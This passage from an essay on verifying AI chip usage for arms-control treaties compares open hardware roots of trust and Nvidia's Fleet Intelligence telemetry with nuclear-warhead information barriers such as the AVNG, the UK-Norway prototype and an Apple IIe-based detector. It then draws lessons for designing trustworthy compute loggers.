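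Owners can't run their own version of this firmware, because the processor accepts only code that AMD has signed. An exact rebuild would still help outsiders check AMD's binary, but they seem to have made little use of the release for that purpose. In 2026, for example, Trask and colleagues still trusted the security processor's firmware without checking it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service is the closest thing to usage reporting now in operation on AI chips. It collects data on the use, power, temperature and faults of GPUs in customers' data centers. Nvidia says a small program called an agent runs on each server and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud. The agent's source code is public, and customers can inspect its output before they install it. The agent only reads data and doesn't change the server's settings.

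A customer can check what the agent sends, but not whether the figures it receives from the GPU are accurate. Those figures start in hardware counters and pass through unpublished Nvidia firmware on the GPU. Nvidia made much of its Linux driver open source in 2022, but the driver loads a closed, signed program onto the GPU System Processor. Outsiders also can't rerun Nvidia's formal SPARK proofs.

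The service also checks the GPU's firmware. The agent collects measurements signed by the GPU and forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service. That service compares them with reference values Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass therefore means only that the GPU is running firmware Nvidia released, which could still undercount usage.

A simpler way for a host to cheat would be to edit the agent, which runs on the host's server. Nvidia describes signatures on the firmware measurements but not on the usage figures. If the edited agent reported 40 percent utilization instead of 80, the attestation would still pass, because the GPU's firmware would be unchanged. This hardly matters to a cloud company that wants to find broken GPUs, because it has no reason to falsify its own data.

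What Nvidia publishes about Fleet Intelligence matters more now that the US government will rely on the service. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which mostly rent GPUs to AI developers, must use it to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department. The service had been largely voluntary until then, according to TechPowerUp. New American rules on remote access to AI chips had taken effect eleven days before the announcement.

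The requirement concerns location, not the amount of computing. Even so, it makes one company the vendor, the collector of the evidence and the judge of the attestation, on behalf of its own government. Fleet Intelligence also has limited reach. At the time of the announcement, it covered just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one large AI data center can hold. It can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

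### The dispute over the H20

China had already questioned what Nvidia's closed firmware might do. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification in advanced AI chips. Vietnam Star reported that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned the company to hand over supporting documents and explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits.

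Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors for remote access or control. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, rejected proposals for built-in off switches, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them.

The regulator published no technical finding, and Nvidia did not publish the firmware. Either side could be right on the public evidence, because tests of a finished chip can't rule out a hidden trigger. Reber gives a good reason for a company not to build an off switch, but a Chinese buyer can't use his argument to check whether a chip has one.

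Fleet Intelligence doesn't contradict the denial, because customers install the agent themselves and can read its code. But it won't reassure H20 buyers much. They have seen Nvidia make a largely voluntary tool a requirement for some foreign customers, and the service can't attest the firmware of Hopper chips such as the H20.

### The releases and the chain of claims

The table compares the four releases with the claims an audit must establish. An entry under Caliptra or OpenTitan applies only to the published block, not to the accelerator around it.

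| Claim | Caliptra | OpenTitan | AMD's EPYC firmware | Nvidia Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification is right | Public, no usage logging | Public, no usage logging | Public interface, no usage logging | No public specification for the GPU firmware |
| Source meets it | Public, with outside review | Public | Public for one part | Public for the agent only |
| Binary came from source | Source revision and hashes listed for each release | Source and build tools public | Outsiders still largely trust AMD | Can't be checked for the GPU |
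| Chip runs that binary | Signed measurements, which outsiders can compare with their own build | Signed measurements | Signed report of the version | Nvidia judges against its own values |
| Silicon is as described | RTL public, finished chip closed | RTL public, some circuits closed | Closed | Closed |
| Updates don't undo this | Vendor and owner sign | Chip maker and owner each control some stages | AMD signs | Nvidia signs |

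Caliptra comes closest to supporting an audit. Its gaps are mostly where it connects to the rest of the chip, which is awkward for a usage log because the counter is outside Caliptra. Nvidia's system has readings from real accelerators but almost none of the evidence that a distrustful government would want. A treaty would need to combine the two, with a counter like those in Nvidia's GPUs feeding an open logger beside a root of trust like Caliptra. Nvidia is familiar with both systems because it helps govern Caliptra.

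### Why the rest stays closed

Chip companies publish the parts of their designs that they don't compete on. Hemaprabhu Jayanna, an AMD security director, told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra, a root of trust, "is not a story of differentiation". Every data-center chip needs a root of trust, and customers gain little from having several incompatible ones. Companies have more reason to withhold the firmware that manages an accelerator's memory, power and scheduling, because it can show a rival how the chip achieves its speed.

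Some of the material also belongs to other companies. Chip designers license memory and analog circuits from suppliers and receive the factory's cell library under confidentiality agreements. Caliptra's exclusion of the factory's components and analog circuits and the closed parts of OpenTitan's production chip reflect this. Vendors also worry that publishing more would help attackers.

These reasons are sound for most of an accelerator but weak for a usage counter. A circuit that adds up completed operations reveals little about how the chip performs them. The wires that feed the counter are more sensitive, so a vendor might reasonably show them only to a few laboratories.

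Caliptra's origin suggests that vendors might go that far if their sales depended on it. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require the block in every computing, networking and storage chip they buy for their data centers. This gave suppliers a commercial reason to adopt an open root of trust, even if they might never have opened their own. Governments could likewise make an auditable counter a condition of sale, and a requirement shared by the United States and China would cover most of the AI chip market.

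## Nuclear inspection devices that both sides had to trust

Since the late 1980s, researchers have been trying to build a nuclear inspection device that two rival governments can both trust. Under a treaty that limits warheads, inspectors may have to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. They could tell from its radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets about its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a closed system that measures the radiation and shows only a green light for pass or a red light for fail. In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, entrants had to sabotage the software for such a device.

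Like a usage logger, an information barrier has one narrow task and a very small output, and both sides have reason to distrust it. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) objects that the barrier shifts the problem to electronics and software, where hidden functions could leak secrets to the inspectors or pass fake warheads as real.

The device can judge an object in two ways. The attribute approach checks agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The template approach compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one that inspectors picked at random from a missile. The recording is secret, so the parties have to store it where neither can misuse it.

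### Certification and authentication

In practitioners' terms, the host certifies the equipment and the inspector authenticates it. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk 2007) defines certification as the procedures by which the owner of the measured items verifies that the equipment does not reveal sensitive information. Authentication consists of the procedures for verifying that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it in a way that would falsify the results. *Tools for Authentication* (White 2008) adds that software must do only its intended job, and do it reliably "over many years".

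Certification includes checking for radio signals, sounds and less obvious leaks of information. For example, if the device stops once it has counted enough radiation, inspectors can infer from a short wait that the source is strong. Authentication has to deal with what Tolk calls hidden switches, which performance tests won't find because they make a device work properly during tests and give false results only in real use.

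Authentication and certification both benefit from a simple, modular and fully documented design. But as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, each side wants the final private inspection, because the other side could alter the device afterwards. Once the device has measured a warhead, the host also has good reason to keep it on site.

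### A Russian device with American observers

The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built an attribute device called the AVNG in Sarov, with American funding. According to the Los Alamos bibliography *AVNG*, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency took part in the initial design. The AVNG tested a sealed container for three attributes: whether it held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, a sign of weapons-grade material.

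*The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes a neutron detector with 164 helium-filled tubes and a germanium detector for gamma rays, both inside a shielded room. Optical fibers connected the room to a control panel outside. The engineers first tried to build the control electronics from individual components, but the design had more than a hundred signal lines and proved unreliable. They switched to standard industrial modules, which also made it easier for an inspector to see what each part did. The control computer would not start a measurement until the operators had calibrated the detectors and measured the background radiation.

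The AVNG showed only the lights in secure mode, but when it measured unclassified plutonium in open mode, a monitor displayed the full results. Open-mode tests are useful only if the device behaves the same way in both modes. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the designers tried to ensure this. One computer controlled the mode and another made the measurements. Data could flow only from the measuring computer to the controlling one, so the measuring computer received no signal that a test was under way. A dishonest program could still recognize the test samples by their radiation and give correct answers only for those.

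VNIIEF demonstrated the device over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the work by telephone, and watched a video of it each afternoon. To confirm that the video was genuine, they told the operators at chosen moments to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over objects that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording.

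| Plutonium sample | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every measurement produced the correct lights. The device also gave the right result for a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It shut itself down when the operators opened a door, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power. The project had made a fourth plutonium sample whose mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 put it at both thresholds, where mistakes are most likely, but the day-by-day account lists no measurement of it.

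The Americans knew the AVNG's design well from years of joint meetings, but that knowledge was weaker evidence than examining the machine themselves. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an earlier American demonstration at which Russian visitors chose a sample for remeasurement and then looked at the equipment up close.

The project succeeded partly because it was narrow. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, says the two sides had agreed on the three attributes and on the need for a barrier, which spared them a much harder negotiation. They met twice a year in the early stages and spoke every month, yet Luke thinks they should have communicated more. The work took much too long, and staff turnover delayed it further. Engineers presented the general requirements for such a device in 2001, eight years before the demonstration.

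### The British and Norwegian barrier

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007. It was the first project of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They built two prototypes to the same design, one in each country. Each had a germanium detector and a battery-powered unit made from commercial parts. The unit erased its data as soon as it had shown a red or green light.

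Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe testing the prototypes in a mock inspection in June 2009. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, while Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". Swapping roles reduced the risk of revealing real weapons secrets. The exercise used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and it gave the right answer each time. But both sides only pretended to certify and authenticate the barrier, so the exercise didn't test whether real adversaries could have trusted the result.

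Maintaining custody was difficult even for a few days. The inspectors mixed glitter into the glue on each seal and photographed the random pattern, so that the hosts couldn't replace the seal unnoticed. The method worked well, but some seals peeled off painted walls, and the inspectors found the vehicles almost impossible to seal. Applying and checking so many seals took a long time. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised.

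The teams also identified an "initialization problem". The barrier could show that a container held the declared material, but not that the material came from the declared bomb. A usage logger has a similar problem if the usage counter is wrong.

In December 2010 the two countries held another exercise, this time with Britain as the host and Norway as the inspector. The organizers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The inspectors received no building plans or details of how the container was made, so they couldn't judge whether the host could fool the detector. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, concludes that the parties should settle detailed procedures before the inspectors arrive.

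In 2012 the team moved on to real plutonium, measuring samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland. It then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014. The team also wrote the software twice, in the high-level language Ada and in assembly code, to find out which was easier to authenticate. The 2015 paper gives no error rates and describes the barrier as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

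### A warhead detector built from an Apple IIe

In 2015 a team at Princeton University built a template device called the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX) around a small commercial circuit board. Most of its software was open source, but it ran under Linux on a modern processor, and the processor and board designs were proprietary. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a second version, IBX II, that ran on an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s.

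The Apple's processor, the MOS 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have photographed its circuits, worked out the complete diagram, and built a working copy from individual transistors. Its age also helps, because anyone who wanted to sabotage it in the 1970s would have had to anticipate a warhead detector that nobody had designed yet. A complicated hidden program would also be hard to fit on such a slow, simple processor.

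IBX II records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the object has 10,100, the bin adds 1 to the score. If the object has 11,000, the bin adds 100, which was the limit Kütt and Glaser chose for their tests. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then another 150 times with a weak cesium source added, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. The spectra were essentially as good as those from a modern detector system. The device needed about 4,000 bytes of software and less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

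The prototype has the timing leak that Tolk warned about. It stops after a fixed number of counts, which takes 131 seconds at 2,000 counts a second but 262 seconds at 1,000, so inspectors who time the measurement could estimate how strongly the object radiates. In the Norwegian exercise the hosts took away the inspectors' watches, but people can count seconds in their heads. Showing the light only after a fixed time would be a simple fix.

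The argument from age also doesn't cover the whole device. Kütt and Glaser designed two new cards for the Apple, and every reading passes through a converter on one of them. Factories still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that a particular chip is old or that its circuits match the known design. The team planned to study X-ray microscopy as a way to check this.

Other researchers have tried simpler hardware and more flexible software. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) replaces digital electronics with about 500 analog parts, each roughly a centimeter in size. In *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (2024), Negus, Goss and colleagues look for a way to avoid custom hardware and its restrictions. In 2019 Kütt and Glaser wrote that after thirty years of research, no device had satisfied both a host and an inspector.

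### Letting the inspector choose

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device, so the best-known compromise is to build several copies. The 2012 procedure from MacArthur and colleagues has six steps.

1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
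4. The inspector takes the second copy apart in its own laboratory.
5. Both sides test the first copy at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The host keeps the copy that has measured a warhead, and the inspector never has to open it. Suppose the host builds ten copies, and the inspector uses one and dismantles three. If the host rigs one copy, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector uses it. If the host rigs two, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles only unrigged ones rises to 13 percent, but the inspector has a 53 percent chance of finding a rigged copy. Rigging more than two lowers the host's chance of success. These figures assume that the inspector recognizes a rigged copy after taking it apart.

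They also assume that nobody changes either copy after the choice. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues) warns that people often treat random selection as a cure-all, although it mostly replaces one problem with another. It gives the inspector more time and better equipment, but both sides then have to watch the chosen copies continuously, which is especially hard with a large machine deep inside the host's country. The paper suggests building devices from modules that are small enough to carry home but large enough to keep track of.

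Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which inspectors buy parts and compilers anonymously so that a saboteur doesn't know which ones to alter. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) explores a related approach, supplying the hardware and firmware separately. For a logger, a government could buy general-purpose processors before anyone decided what program they would run.

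### Which practices would work for AI chips

A warhead inspection might need a handful of devices for a few days with inspectors in the building, whereas a treaty on AI could involve millions of accelerators that run for years with no inspector present.

| Practice | On the accelerator | On a separate logger |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Unlikely, because of trade secrets | Practical |
| Tests with known inputs | Practical | Practical |
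| Random selection and dismantling | Practical but expensive | Practical and cheap |
| Checking every transistor | Impractical | Possible with a small, old design |
| Continuous joint custody | Impractical for each chip | Possible for a limited number of sealed units |

Random selection is easier with AI chips because inspectors at a data center can dismantle hundreds of them, enough to detect even a small share of altered ones, whereas nuclear inspectors have to choose among a few expensive copies of a device. Because the chips are produced commercially, a host could also buy them through an intermediary. That would make the host harder to target with a special spying version, although export controls that require sellers to identify their customers would make such purchases difficult. Inspectors could buy chips the same way for comparison, but they would still need samples from the host's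 site, because a vendor helping the host could send it different chips.

Inspectors could also take a separate logger apart after use, which is another advantage over a warhead detector. Tolk rules this out for a device that has measured a sensitive item, and the British and Norwegian teams excluded the data-processing module from inspection after use. But a logger with no connection to the accelerator's memory never receives the host's models or data. Once the host had confirmed that the unit stored only the log and the parties had retired its signing key, the inspectors could take it home and examine a unit that had produced part of the log.

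The AVNG's one-way link would also suit a logger. One small processor could read the usage counter, then form and hash each entry, while a second received the inspector's random numbers and signed the results. If data could flow only from the first to the second, the first would get no sign that an inspector was asking questions. The `<=` error in the second processor's copying loop could still damage an entry, but the entry would no longer match its hash.

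Joint custody is the hardest practice to extend to AI chips. If checking a seal took five minutes, a yearly check of one million individually sealed chips would take about 42 person-years. One seal on each rack of 72 chips would reduce this to about seven person-months, but technicians have to open racks for repairs. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a million chips would have about 540 interruptions a day. If one in ten required opening a rack, inspectors would have to witness more than 50 repairs a day. They could seal the logging units separately so that most repairs wouldn't break those seals. But Norway and the United Kingdom warn that a state with enough time could exploit any weakness in a seal.

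An old processor such as the 6502 is probably fast enough for a logger, but it would not protect the logger's signing key. If it took a fifth of a second to calculate a hash, it could easily link one log entry a minute, and a daily signature that needed 1,000 hashes would take a little over three minutes. A warhead detector can show its result to an inspector standing beside it, but a logger has to keep its key secret from the host for years. The 6502 stores data in separate memory chips, so a host could read the key from the wires that connect them to the processor. The parties would need a simple processor with its own memory inside a sealed, tamper-resistant unit, even though those protections would make it harder to inspect than an Apple IIe.

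The parties also have to authenticate every new version of the logger. New hardware raises a similar problem because, if a joint design took eight years, as the AVNG did, several generations of accelerators would be released before it was ready. The parties should therefore agree on a standard connection between the counter and the logger, so that the same logger can work with each new accelerator.

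The usage counter has to stay on the accelerator, so inspectors can check it mainly by running known workloads, which serve the same purpose as the AVNG's plutonium samples, and by dismantling accelerators at random. They need both methods because tests alone could miss a hidden switch.
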